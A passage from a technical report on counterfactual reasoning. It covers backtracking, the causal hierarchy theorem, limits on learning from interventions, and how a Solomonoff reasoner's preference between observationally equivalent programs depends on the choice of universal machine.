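Choosing among these answers requires a measure of how close each alternative background is to the actual one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues express this closeness as a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds. If several backgrounds fit the actual facts, the calculation must also start from a distribution over those, which is the problem *Transporting the Past* (2026) addresses. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that unrestricted backtracking may also alter things unrelated to making the supposed event happen, so it adds a rule about which parts may change.

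The important result for COPY and TWO-SOURCE is a theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues. Suppose two models have the same variables and the same background inputs, with the same probabilities for those inputs, and give every variable the same value for every setting of the inputs. Then they agree on all backtracking counterfactuals, whatever measure of closeness they share. This is because calculating a backtracking counterfactual uses only the values that result from each setting of the inputs, not the rules that produced them.

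Three models with one background input, U, illustrate the theorem. In the table, U is actually 1, so X and Y are both 1.

| Rules | Y if someone sets X to 0 | X if someone sets Y to 0 | Y had X been 0, by backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| X := U, Y := X | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y := U, X := Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X := U, Y := U | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interventions distinguish all three models, but backtracking distinguishes none, because X could have been 0 only if U had been 0, and then Y would have been 0 too. The first model is COPY and the third is TWO-SOURCE, in the versions where U is a bit supplied from outside. If g is built into the programs instead, there is no background input to change, so supposing that X was 0 at step 3 contradicts the rules, and backtracking gives no answer for either program.

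A reasoner that knows how X and Y depend on the supplied bit, and has a measure of closeness, can therefore answer every backtracking question without choosing between COPY and TWO-SOURCE. It has to choose only when asked what would happen if X changed while the supplied bit stayed the same.

People ask both kinds of question. In psychological experiments reviewed by von Kügelgen and colleagues, people tended to backtrack when asked what would have caused an imagined event, but mostly didn't when asked about its effects. The philosopher Julian Reiss has argued that historians' counterfactuals backtrack, and noticed that such counterfactuals can't distinguish a chain of causes from a common cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that the two kinds lie on a continuum, because the choice of which variables to hold fixed can allow or forbid backtracking.

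The theorem requires more than equal probabilities. PRODUCT and SEPARATE, the two models with hidden coins, have equal probabilities, but if the first coin had landed the other way and the second had stayed the same, X₂ would have changed in PRODUCT and not in SEPARATE. Backtracking can therefore distinguish these models, although it can't distinguish COPY from TWO-SOURCE.

### Two programs with the same probabilities and the same arrows

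*Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2023) shows that knowing which variables directly influence which others isn't enough to settle the remaining counterfactuals. The paper uses probabilistic logic programs, whose clauses each make something true with a certain probability when the clause's conditions hold. Here are two such programs about a medical treatment, which this report calls ADD and SWITCH.

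| | ADD | SWITCH |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patient receives treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First route to recovery | 0.5, treated or not | 0.5, only if untreated |
| Second route to recovery | 0.4, only if treated | 0.7, only if treated |

In SWITCH, a treated patient recovers with probability 0.7. In ADD, a treated patient fails to recover only if both routes fail, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance of recovery is again 0.7. Untreated patients recover with probability 0.5 in both programs. The programs also have the same dependency graph, a single arrow from treatment to recovery, and they give the same probability of recovery if a doctor treats everyone.

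Suppose an untreated patient has recovered. Would the same patient have recovered with treatment? In ADD, the first route must have succeeded, and it works for treated patients too, so the answer is yes with probability 1. In SWITCH, the route that succeeded isn't available to treated patients, who rely on the second route, so the probability is 0.7. More data of the same kind would never show which answer is right.

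Rückschloß and Weitkämper then define a restricted class of programs in which the probabilities and the dependency graph together determine the program. The graph can't contain loops. Every clause must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and no two clauses may have the same conditions and the same effect. Some effects also need a clause without conditions. No clause may require that something is false. This excludes SWITCH, because one of its clauses requires that the patient is untreated.

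The proof also shows how to reconstruct the program. The learner looks at how each effect's probability rises as more of its possible causes are present. Recovery has a probability of 0.5 without treatment, so the program must have an unconditional clause with probability 0.5. Treatment raises the probability of recovery to 0.7, so there must be a second clause that requires treatment. If this clause has probability p, then 1 − 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.7, so p = 0.4 and the reconstructed program is ADD.

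The data are the same as before, so the answer of 1 rather than 0.7 comes from the restriction. In a program whose clauses never require anything to be false, a cause can add new ways for an effect to occur but can't block existing ones. For the patient, this means that treatment never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it. That may be reasonable for some treatments, but it is false for any treatment that harms a few of the people who receive it. Rückschloß and Weitkämper note that existing learning algorithms search only programs of this kind unless they receive extra background knowledge. Anyone who uses such an algorithm without that knowledge to answer counterfactual questions is therefore assuming that causes never block an effect.

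The theorem can't help a reasoner choose between COPY and TWO-SOURCE. It takes the dependency graph as given, but the two programs differ in whether that graph has an arrow from X to Y. It also excludes clauses that hold with certainty, and COPY always copies X into Y.

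## What observations can establish about counterfactuals

Data of one kind may settle some causal questions and leave others open, so researchers sort them into three levels. Observational questions are about what happens when nobody interferes. Interventional questions are about what happens when someone sets a variable to a chosen value. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen in it. This sense of "counterfactual" is narrower than the one in "counterfactual structure", which also covers the results of interventions.

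### Three levels of causal question

The versions of COPY and TWO-SOURCE that take a bit U from outside can illustrate all three levels. Suppose a fair coin toss determines U. U reaches Y through X in COPY and directly in TWO-SOURCE.

| Level | Question | COPY | TWO-SOURCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | In runs where X happens to be 1, how often is Y 1? | always | always |
| Interventional | If someone sets X to 1 in every run, how often is Y 1? | always | half the time |
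| Counterfactual | X and Y were both 1 in this run. Would Y have been 1 if X had been 0? | no | yes |

A structural causal model includes a probability for each setting of its background inputs, so we can use it to answer observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe the calculations in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. For an observational question, we run the model's rules on every background setting and add up the probabilities of the settings that produce the result in question. For an interventional question, we replace one variable's rule with a constant first, then do the same. For a counterfactual question, we make a separate copy of the model for each circumstance in the question, and run all the copies on the same background setting so that they describe the same case. We then add up the probabilities of the settings for which every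 copy gives the required result.

Plečko and Bareinboim use a simplified model of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Each applicant has two hidden numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A lower first number means a stronger inclination towards science, and a lower second number means a better impression at interview. Women apply to a science department if their first number is below 0.5, and men if theirs is below 0.7. Science departments admit applicants whose second number is below 0.8, while arts and humanities departments admit only those below 0.1. The model admits 45% of women and 59% of men, which matches the gap of 14 percentage points in the real data.

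About a quarter of the rejected women would have got in as men. For such a woman, being a man must change the department, so her inclination number must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Her impression must also be good enough for science but not for arts, so her impression number must lie between 0.1 and 0.8. Both conditions hold with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the departments reject 55% of women, so the fraction is 0.14/0.55 ≈ 0.25. We can't confirm this figure from admissions records, because we never see the same applicant's result both as a woman and as a man.

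### Two models that every experiment confuses

Experiments can't always determine the counterfactuals either, as PRODUCT and SEPARATE showed. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, analyse a version of PRODUCT with 0 in place of −1. One hidden coin determines X, and another determines whether Y equals X or is its opposite. In SEPARATE, X has no effect on Y.

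The two models give the same results in every experiment but assign different probabilities to Y being both 1 if X were 1 and 0 if X were 0. This probability is called the probability of necessity and sufficiency. We can calculate it by sorting the hidden background into four dispositions, the four ways Y could depend on X.

| Disposition of Y | Y if X is set to 0 | Y if X is set to 1 | Probability in the two-coin model | Probability if Y ignores X |
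|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies X | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Reverses X | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the probability in the "copies X" row, which is 1/2 in the two-coin model and 0 in the other. An experiment can't measure this probability alone. When the experimenter sets X to 1, Y is 1 if its disposition is either "copies X" or "always 1", so the experiment measures only their combined probability.

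Probability can therefore move between the rows without any experiment detecting it. Ibeling and Icard start with a model in which X has no effect on Y. They subtract a small probability ε from each of the two "always" rows and add ε to each of the "copies X" and "reverses X" rows. Every observational and interventional probability stays the same, but the probability of necessity and sufficiency rises from 0 to ε.

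Experimental results do set limits on counterfactuals. Let r₀ be the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 0, and r₁ the probability that Y is 1 when someone sets X to 1. *WorldKernel* (Rovai, 2026) uses the standard result that the probability that Y would be 1 in both circumstances is at least the larger of 0 and r₀ + r₁ − 1, and at most the smaller of r₀ and r₁. For the coins, r₀ and r₁ are both 1/2, so the limits are 0 and 1/2. The probability is 0 in the two-coin model and 1/2 in the model where setting X never changes Y.

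The limits can be far apart in realistic cases. If 45% of women and 59% of men are admitted, the share of applicants who would get in whichever gender they were could be anywhere from 4% to 45%. The share of rejected women who would have got in as men could then be anywhere from about a quarter to all of them. The Berkeley model gives a quarter, the lowest share these rates allow, because it assumes that an applicant's impression number would be the same under either gender and that being a man never hurts.

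### The causal hierarchy theorem

In 2022 Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard published the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that such gaps are normal. A higher level collapses to a lower one for a given model if every model that matches the given model at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. Data from the lower level would then be enough to answer all the higher-level questions about that model. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the theorem, the models for which this happens form a set of measure zero.

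*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that for any model, there is another with the same observational probabilities but different interventional ones. There are, however, exceptional models whose interventional probabilities do determine their counterfactual ones.

A set has measure zero if a point picked at random has zero probability of falling in it. The diagonal of a square has measure zero, for example, although it contains infinitely many points. The theorem represents causal models as points in a space of probabilities, with models that agree on every counterfactual sharing one point. In that space, the set of points for which the levels collapse has measure zero.

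That conclusion depends on how someone picks the model. A reasoner that starts with some weight on every program, rather than picking a point from a continuous space, may put a lot of weight on a single exceptional program. It therefore can't ignore the exceptions just because they have measure zero.

The hierarchy theorem also applies to more flexible learning methods. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) studies causal models whose rules are neural networks. These models can reproduce the observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities of any structural causal model the paper considers. But the paper derives a version of the theorem for them too, because many networks can match the same observations and still give different interventional and counterfactual probabilities. A learner may therefore be able to represent the true model without having the data to identify it.

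### Assumptions that no experiment can verify

People usually close these gaps with assumptions, for example that a treatment never harms anyone. Ibeling and Icard prove that experiments can't verify any assumption strong enough to settle every counterfactual from experimental data. Their proof uses the topological notion of a meager set.

A set is nowhere dense if every region, however small, contains a smaller region that misses the set. A line in a square is nowhere dense because any disc contains a smaller disc that doesn't touch the line. A meager set is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets. This kind of smallness differs from having measure zero, since some meager sets have positive measure.

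Ibeling and Icard's theorem is about the combined results of all possible experiments. It states that the sets of results that determine every counterfactual are meager among those a causal model could produce.

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, enough tosses will support the hypothesis that the probability is above 0.5. But no number of tosses can verify that a coin's probability is exactly 0.5, because a coin with a probability of 0.5001 would produce almost the same results. A longer series could rule out 0.5001, but some closer values would always remain.

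Ibeling and Icard call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of tests, on larger and larger samples, whose chance of accepting it approaches 1 when it is true and stays below a fixed bound at every sample size when it is false. A known theorem shows that this is possible only if the hypothesis has a margin, meaning that if it is true for one assignment of probabilities, it is also true for all those close enough to it. A meager set of assignments has no margin anywhere, since it can't contain a whole region, however small.

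The limits on Y's two possible results meet at a single value only if r₀ or r₁ is exactly 0 or 1. Otherwise, probability can be moved between the four dispositions without changing r₀ or r₁. An experimenter who knew only r₀ and r₁ would therefore have to verify, with no margin for error, that one of them was exactly 0 or 1, and a finite sample can't do that.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees a result from every conceivable experiment at each step, and it still holds if the learner also knows the order in time of all the variables. Experiments can still sometimes refute an assumption that settles the counterfactuals. In the medical example, the rule that causes never block their effects selected ADD over SWITCH. If treatment had lowered the recovery rate, experiments would have refuted that rule. Since treatment raised the rate, support for the rule has to come from knowledge of how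 the treatment works.

### The exception for deterministic programs

The exceptional models include all the fully deterministic ones, in which each intervention has only one possible result. If setting X to 1 is certain to make Y 1, and setting X to 0 is certain to make Y 0, then it is also certain that Y would be 1 in the first circumstance and 0 in the second. The model has no hidden randomness that could connect the two circumstances in different ways.

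Ibeling and Icard give this argument for models with finitely many variables. A world program that runs forever has infinitely many, and their theorem for infinite models excludes deterministic ones. But the same argument works for a deterministic program, because the possible interventions on finitely many of its variables can be listed, and if the result for each intervention on the list is certain, all the results together are certain.

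Two deterministic world programs can therefore disagree about what would have happened in a particular case only if they disagree about the result of some intervention. COPY and TWO-SOURCE produce the same observations, but they disagree about the counterfactual because they disagree about what would follow if someone set X. A reasoner may be unsure which program is true, but each program gives definite answers.

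Even in a deterministic world, an experimenter can't see both what happens when X is set to 0 at step 3 and what happens when it is set to 1, because step 3 happens only once. The experimenter would have to learn a rule from other steps and use it to infer the unobserved result. Whether a reasoner inside the world can perform such interventions at all is a separate problem.

When a program makes random choices, its counterfactuals depend on how the causal model represents those choices. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, discusses this for language models, which generate text by repeatedly drawing the next piece at random. Suppose a language model picks output 1 from 1,000 outputs that are equally likely whatever the prompt. If the random draw stays fixed and selects outputs in the same way, the model would certainly have picked output 1 under a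 different prompt. If the different prompt comes with a fresh draw, the probability is 1 in 1,000. The output probabilities are the same on both accounts. Beckers prefers fresh draws because, if the details of the random number generator count, the answer could depend on whether someone ran the model on Tuesday or Wednesday.

### Errors that more observations cannot reduce

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that observations generally don't determine the effects of interventions, but not how often a learner will be wrong as a result. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that, for any two models that fit the data, the learner's error rate is at least d/2 if the wrong one of them is true, where d is the fraction of possible interventions on which the models disagree. The data would be the same whichever model was true, so the learner would give the same answers. Wherever the models disagree, each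 answer must be wrong under at least one of them. The learner's error rates under the two models therefore add up to at least d, and the larger is at least half of that. The same limit applies to the average error rate of a learner that guesses at random.

Observations can't settle every counterfactual because some combinations of values never occur. We can write the rule for a variable as a table with one line for each combination of its inputs. Observations fill in the lines for combinations that occur. If m lines are empty and each could contain a 0 or a 1, 2ᵐ sets of rules fit the data perfectly. More data will eventually fill the lines for rare combinations, but lines for impossible combinations stay empty.

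Consider the rule for Y in a program that could use both X and g. Since X always equals g(t), the record fills only two of the four lines: Y is 0 when both are 0, and 1 when both are 1. Four rules fit:

- Y copies X.
- Y copies g.
- Y is 1 only if both are 1.
- Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

The first rule belongs to COPY and the second to TWO-SOURCE, but the other two reproduce the record just as well.

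Khanzadeh and colleagues built their experiment with coloured digits around a gap of this kind. Each image contained three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A pointer below 5 selected the left digit, and a pointer of 5 or more selected the right one. The correct label was 1 if the selected digit was 5 or more. In ordinary images, each digit's colour indicated whether it was 5 or more, so a network could find the label without recognising any digits.

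The researchers then tested the networks on images in which they had recoloured one digit or swapped it for one of the other size. The table gives the share of these edits for which the networks' labels differed from the shape-based labels.

| Training images | Colour always matches size | 1 digit in 100 has a random colour | 1 digit in 10 has a random colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
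| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

When colour always matched size, 600 times as much data made almost no difference. Labels based on colour differ from labels based on shape on 26.6% of the edits, which is almost exactly the networks' figure. More data did help when as few as 1 in 100 digits had a random colour.

### Using some interventions to settle the rest

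An experimenter doesn't have to try every intervention. The method of Khanzadeh and colleagues starts with a set of candidate models that fit the data so far. It finds the least resource-intensive intervention for which two candidates predict different results, tries it, and drops every candidate that was wrong. It stops when no permitted intervention could separate the remaining candidates. Many may remain, and they may differ in other ways. But if the true model was in the original set, it is still among them, so they all correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention, including those nobody tried.

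The researchers used this method to find out what 15 image classifiers responded to. Each network had a separate internal unit for each digit, and the candidates specified how each unit might respond to shape, colour or a mixture of both. After 3,000 ordinary images, 69 of the 72 numbers in a candidate were still unconstrained or only roughly known. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to what a network responded to, since every network scored at least 98.6% and the ones that relied on colour scored highest, at 100%.

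Interventions did much better. The edits could change the digits' colours by a total of up to half the distance between green and red, which gave about 212 possible edits per image. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits to certify a network's responses to all of them, within a small tolerance. In the tests with these and larger edits, the candidates included the true description in 1,728 runs, and every certificate in those runs was correct.

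The guarantee fails if the truth isn't among the candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three more networks in which the unit that seemed to report the pointer had no effect on the output, which depended instead on a second, hidden route. Every candidate wrongly implied that changing the unit would affect which digit the network selected. Because the candidates agreed about this, nothing led the method to test it. When the researchers allowed changes to that unit as well as larger edits to the images, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate. Checking each false certificate with twenty random interventions exposed only 69% of them.

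A reasoner that considers only COPY and TWO-SOURCE could make the same mistake. Suppose the world runs the variant of COPY that prints 1 whenever someone is holding X. The reasoner holds X at 0 during step 3, when g(t) is 1. COPY predicts a 0 and TWO-SOURCE predicts a 1. The variant prints a 1, so the reasoner rules out COPY, accepts TWO-SOURCE and stops. Holding X at 0 during step 4 would have revealed the error, because the variant would print a 1 where TWO-SOURCE predicts a 0. But COPY also predicts a 0 there, so a reasoner who wanted only to choose between the two would have no reason to try it.

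## What a Solomonoff reasoner concludes about equivalent programs

A Solomonoff reasoner may prefer either COPY or TWO-SOURCE, even though observations can't distinguish them. The preference comes from the weights it gives all programs before it observes anything. Both programs predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights never changes.

### Odds that stay the same

Let L(p) be the length of a program p in bits, and let p(x) be the probability that p assigns to an observation history x. After observing x, the reasoner gives p a weight of 2^(−L(p)) × p(x), divided by the total for all programs so that the weights sum to 1. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the formula for programs that are certain to print x. The probability of such a program is its starting weight, 2^(−L(p)), divided by the total starting weight of all programs that print x.

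When we compare two programs, p and q, the total is the same for both and cancels:

odds of p against q = 2^(L(q) − L(p)) × p(x)/q(x)

If p and q are observationally equivalent, then p(x) = q(x) for every x, so the last factor is always 1. Their posterior odds therefore equal their prior odds, 2^(L(q) − L(p)), after any amount of data.

Suppose COPY is 40 bits long and TWO-SOURCE is 43 bits long. The 3-bit difference makes the odds 2³ to 1, or 8 to 1, in favour of COPY. For comparison, let COIN be a 20-bit program that prints random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The table shows the odds when the observed bits match COPY's output.

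| Bits observed | COPY against TWO-SOURCE | COPY against COIN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 20 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 30 | 8 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 8 to 1 | 2⁹⁸⁰ to 1 |

COIN starts with a much higher prior probability than COPY because it is so short, but it gives each observed bit a probability of only one half, while COPY gives it a probability of 1. Each observation therefore doubles the odds in favour of COPY. The 1 at step 3 would eliminate a program that always prints 0. The observations never lower the odds of TWO-SOURCE relative to COPY, either gradually or by eliminating it.

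### The probability of a counterfactual

The reasoner can use the same weights to answer a counterfactual question. The probability of an answer is the total weight of the surviving programs that give it, divided by the total weight of all surviving programs.

For example, we can ask what bit the program would have printed at step 3 if someone had flipped X from 1 to 0 before it set Y. Suppose five programs match the observations. BOTH sets Y to 1 only if X and g(t) are both 1, and EITHER sets Y to 1 if at least one of them is. RING is the minimal machine with three states, which has no separate part for X. The table gives the programs' weights as multiples of 2⁻⁴⁴.

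| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Printed bit if X had been 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| RING | 41 | 8 | no answer |
| TWO-SOURCE | 43 | 2 | 1 |
| BOTH | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| EITHER | 44 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 28. Under COPY and BOTH, the answer is 0, so 0 has probability 17/28, or 61%. The answer 1 has probability 3/28, or 11%. The remaining 8/28, or 29%, belongs to RING, for which the question has no meaning.

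The lengths in this table depend on the universal machine and the answers depend on the variable correspondence, so the data determine neither. If the reasoner matches X with R, the value that TWO-SOURCE computes just before it sets Y, then TWO-SOURCE also answers 0, and the probability of that answer rises to 19/28, or 68%. If the reasoner also decides that X is 1 whenever RING is in the state that prints 1, and 0 otherwise, then RING answers 0 too, and the probability rises to 27/28, or 96%, although the reasoner hasn't observed anything new.

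*Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) points out that several codes may describe the same object, and that their number also affects the prior. If a programming language allowed eight versions of TWO-SOURCE, each 43 bits long, they would have the same total prior weight as a single 40-bit version of COPY. The preference for COPY would then disappear, even though its shortest version was 3 bits shorter.

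Data can change the probability of a counterfactual as long as the remaining programs make different predictions about future observations. Suppose a sixth program copies X into Y but uses a rule that first differs from g at step 1,000. Until then, its weight counts towards the answer 0. At step 1,000 it prints a wrong bit and the reasoner rules it out, so the probability of that answer falls.

Such changes eventually fade. Every deterministic program that will ever print a wrong bit is ruled out at some step. Programs are usually defined so that none is the beginning of another, which lets the machine detect where each one ends. Under that condition, the starting weights of all programs add up to at most 1, so the total weight of the programs that will print a wrong bit but haven't yet shrinks towards 0. The programs that never print a wrong bit all make the same predictions, and the reasoner's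 starting weights determine how the probability is divided among them.

### Predicting without programs

Solomonoff's theory also has a form that doesn't mention individual programs. Leonid Levin developed this form as a mixture, or weighted average, of probability distributions over observation histories. The mixture includes every distribution that a computer can approximate from below and gives each a positive weight.

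*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows how to turn a prior over random programs into a weighted average of distributions. It uses a universal machine that first reads a codeword naming another machine, then runs that machine on the rest of the input. Random coin tosses begin with a given n-bit codeword with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Grouping the programs by codeword therefore gives a weighted average with one distribution for each machine.

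The conversion also works in the other direction. For any mixture whose weights a computer can approximate from below, Wood and colleagues construct a universal machine whose codewords give exactly those weights. The two forms therefore define the same set of priors over observation histories, whereas earlier researchers had shown only that they agree to within a constant factor.

COPY and TWO-SOURCE have the same distribution, which gives probability 1 to every history that agrees with the sequence 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on, and 0 to every other history. The mixture can therefore have a single entry for these two programs along with BOTH, EITHER and RING. If its list repeats a distribution, merging the repeated entries and adding their weights leaves the mixture unchanged. The entry contains only probabilities of observations and has no X that someone could flip, so we can't use it to ask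 what would have happened if X had been different.

Merging the programs doesn't affect the reasoner's predictions. Suppose the five programs in the table have a total weight of 28, and the only other surviving program has a weight of 4 and predicts a different next bit. The bit predicted by the five has a probability of 28/32, or 7/8, both in the program form, where their weights are added up, and in the mixture, where they are a single entry with a weight of 28. The probability would be the same if TWO-SOURCE had most of the 28 and COPY very little, so successful predictions can't show which division of the weight is right.

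Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, treats the result of Wood and colleagues as a representation theorem, meaning that it gives two very different descriptions of the same predictors. The paper also helps explain what Solomonoff's guarantee of good predictions covers. If the data come from some distribution in the mixture, the reasoner's total expected error, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ of that distribution's weight. Here the five programs together weigh 28 × 2⁻⁴⁴, which limits the total expected error to about 39 bits whether the data come from COPY or TWO-SOURCE.

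A reasoner can make exactly the predictions of some Solomonoff prior while giving certain longer programs more weight than shorter ones. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proves that the same set of priors results if the universal machine's input comes from a biased coin instead of a fair one, provided the machine is suitable for that coin. If the coin lands 1 two-thirds of the time, the three-bit program 111 has probability 8/27, while the shorter program 00 has probability 1/9.

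Solomonoff was more interested in prediction than in explanation. Sterkenburg's 2016 paper quotes him as saying that he liked how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic went directly from data to probabilities without considering explanations. A reasoner may still treat each program's weight as its degree of belief in that program's inner structure, but this is an additional assumption that the theorems about prediction don't support.

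### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Defenders of Solomonoff's method often answer worries about the choice of universal machine with the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s. For any two universal machines, there is a number c such that, for every output, the shortest program on one machine is at most c bits longer than the shortest on the other. This is because each machine can run the other's programs through an interpreter of fixed length.

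As a result, the probabilities that two universal machines assign to any sequence differ by at most a fixed factor, however long the sequence is. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) illustrates how strong this condition is by comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability 0.51. The second coin is about 400 million times as likely as the first to produce a run of 1,000 heads. This ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer, so even two coins this similar don't meet the condition.

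The fixed factor can still be huge. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that changing the machine can multiply a hypothesis's share of the total weight by as much as 4ᶜ. One factor of 2ᶜ comes from the change in the hypothesis's length, and the other from the change in the total weight. If c is 100, the limit is about 10⁶⁰.

When two hypotheses make different predictions, enough data can outweigh even this factor. Suppose the change of machine makes COPY 100 bits longer and COIN 10 bits shorter, which shifts the odds against COPY by a factor of 2¹¹⁰. Each observation doubles the odds in favour of COPY, so 110 more observations make up for the change. But observations leave the odds between COPY and TWO-SOURCE unchanged, so no amount of data can make up for a change of machine that shifts those odds, even by a single bit.

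A theorem about converging opinions has the same limitation. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two reasoners who agree about which events have zero probability will almost certainly come to agree about all events as they observe more of the same data. Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* how this applies to Solomonoff reasoners that use different universal machines. The events in the theorem are sets of possible observation sequences, such as all those in which the thousandth bit is 1. The counterfactual "the printed bit would have been 0 if X had been 0" isn't such an event, so two reasoners can converge on every prediction and still disagree about it.

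### Reversing the preference

A universal machine that gives TWO-SOURCE a higher prior probability than COPY is easy to build. The construction starts with a universal machine that has a numbered list of all machines. It reads its input up to and including the first 0, counts the bits read, and runs the machine with that number on the rest of the input. The codeword for machine 1 is 0, for machine 2 it is 10, and so on. Suppose COPY is machine 2 and TWO-SOURCE is machine 5.

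| Codeword | Weight | Original list | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/4 | COPY | TWO-SOURCE |
| 11110 | 1/32 | TWO-SOURCE | COPY |

The original list favours COPY by 8 to 1. To reverse the preference, we swap the two machines' places on the list. Every machine is still on the list, so the new universal machine can still run every program. It also satisfies the definition that Wood and colleagues use, which allows any computable code whose codewords show where they end.

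The swap changes no predictions. COPY and TWO-SOURCE have the same distribution, so their combined weight in the mixture is 1/4 + 1/32 before the swap and 1/32 + 1/4 after it. The two universal machines therefore give every observation history the same probability. Even a perfect argument for using one particular set of Solomonoff predictions wouldn't give us a reason to prefer COPY or TWO-SOURCE.

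The swap reverses the odds between these two codewords, but a universal machine can also run COPY and TWO-SOURCE indirectly. For example, another machine on the list may have its own list, with the two programs in their original places. The swap doesn't change these longer ways of running them, so it may not exactly reverse the odds once we count every way of running each program.

A different construction can favour either program, however we count. Suppose a new machine starts by reading seven bits. If all seven are 0, it runs the rest of the input as a program for the original machine. If they form any of the other 127 combinations, it runs TWO-SOURCE. The new machine is universal, because every old program still works with seven 0s added to the front. But TWO-SOURCE now has at least 127/128 of the total weight, or more than 99%, and its share can't fall below this as long as the observed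 bits match its output. Replacing TWO-SOURCE with COPY would give COPY the same advantage.

Unlike the swap, this construction affects early predictions, since the new machine gives 0, 0, 1 a high probability from the start. The same construction works for hypotheses that make different predictions, though data can then correct the mistake.

### The dispute over the choice of machine

Neth uses a run of zeros to illustrate how predictions depend on the choice of machine. On a "natural" machine, "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s and then 1s". On a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so after ten zeros the reasoner may expect a 1. The name recalls the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things observed so far if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Neth finds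 no reason in Solomonoff's theory to choose the natural machine.

Neth considers how defenders of Solomonoff's approach reply to two objections. One objection is that the probabilities depend on the choice of machine. Defenders reply that this choice matters less as Solomonoff reasoners observe more data, because the reasoners converge. The other objection is that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities. Defenders reply that we can use computable approximations, for example by limiting how long the computer searches for short programs.

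According to Neth, defenders can't rely on both replies, because the approximations may not converge. The argument for this comes from Hilary Putnam (1963). For any computable method of assigning probabilities, we can construct a sequence by repeatedly computing the method's prediction for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the method never learns to predict it and assigns the whole sequence probability zero. Another method may assign it a positive probability, and then the Blackwell-Dubins theorem no longer guarantees agreement between the two.

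For example, one method treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while another is certain that every bit will be 0. After any number of zeros, the first still gives the next 0 a probability of one half, and the second gives it 1. Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff prediction must give up either guaranteed convergence or the claim that we can use it in practice.

For COPY and TWO-SOURCE, the first reply fails even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Neth accepts that ideal reasoners converge in their predictions, so defenders can still accept an ideal that no computer can reach. But two ideal reasoners whose machines differ by the swap agree on every prediction from the start and still disagree about what would have happened if X had been different. Real reasoners, which can only approximate the ideal, may also disagree about predictions.

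Sterkenburg's 2016 paper examines an argument that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity and almost always converge to the truth, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg uses the representation theorem to restate both premises in terms of mixtures. Using the predictors means assuming that the data come from a distribution that a computer can approximate, and they are reliable if that assumption is true. Any mixture of countably many distributions is reliable in the same way if it includes the true distribution, so simplicity isn't what makes the predictors reliable.

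If this criticism is right, Solomonoff's theorem doesn't justify preferring the simpler of two hypotheses even when their predictions differ. The case for preferring COPY to TWO-SOURCE is even weaker, because they predict equally well. If someone repaired the argument and showed that simpler hypotheses predict better, that still wouldn't be a reason to prefer COPY.

Sterkenburg also notes that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in a mixture. Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but he later treated the choice as a way to express prior information.

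Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the invariance theorem depends on whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines first, the probabilities they assign to longer and longer sequences stay within a constant factor of each other. If we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the ratio "can be literally anything". Sterkenburg also argues that calling a prior "simple" adds little, because any prior favours simplicity in some language, namely one that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior assigns the highest probability.

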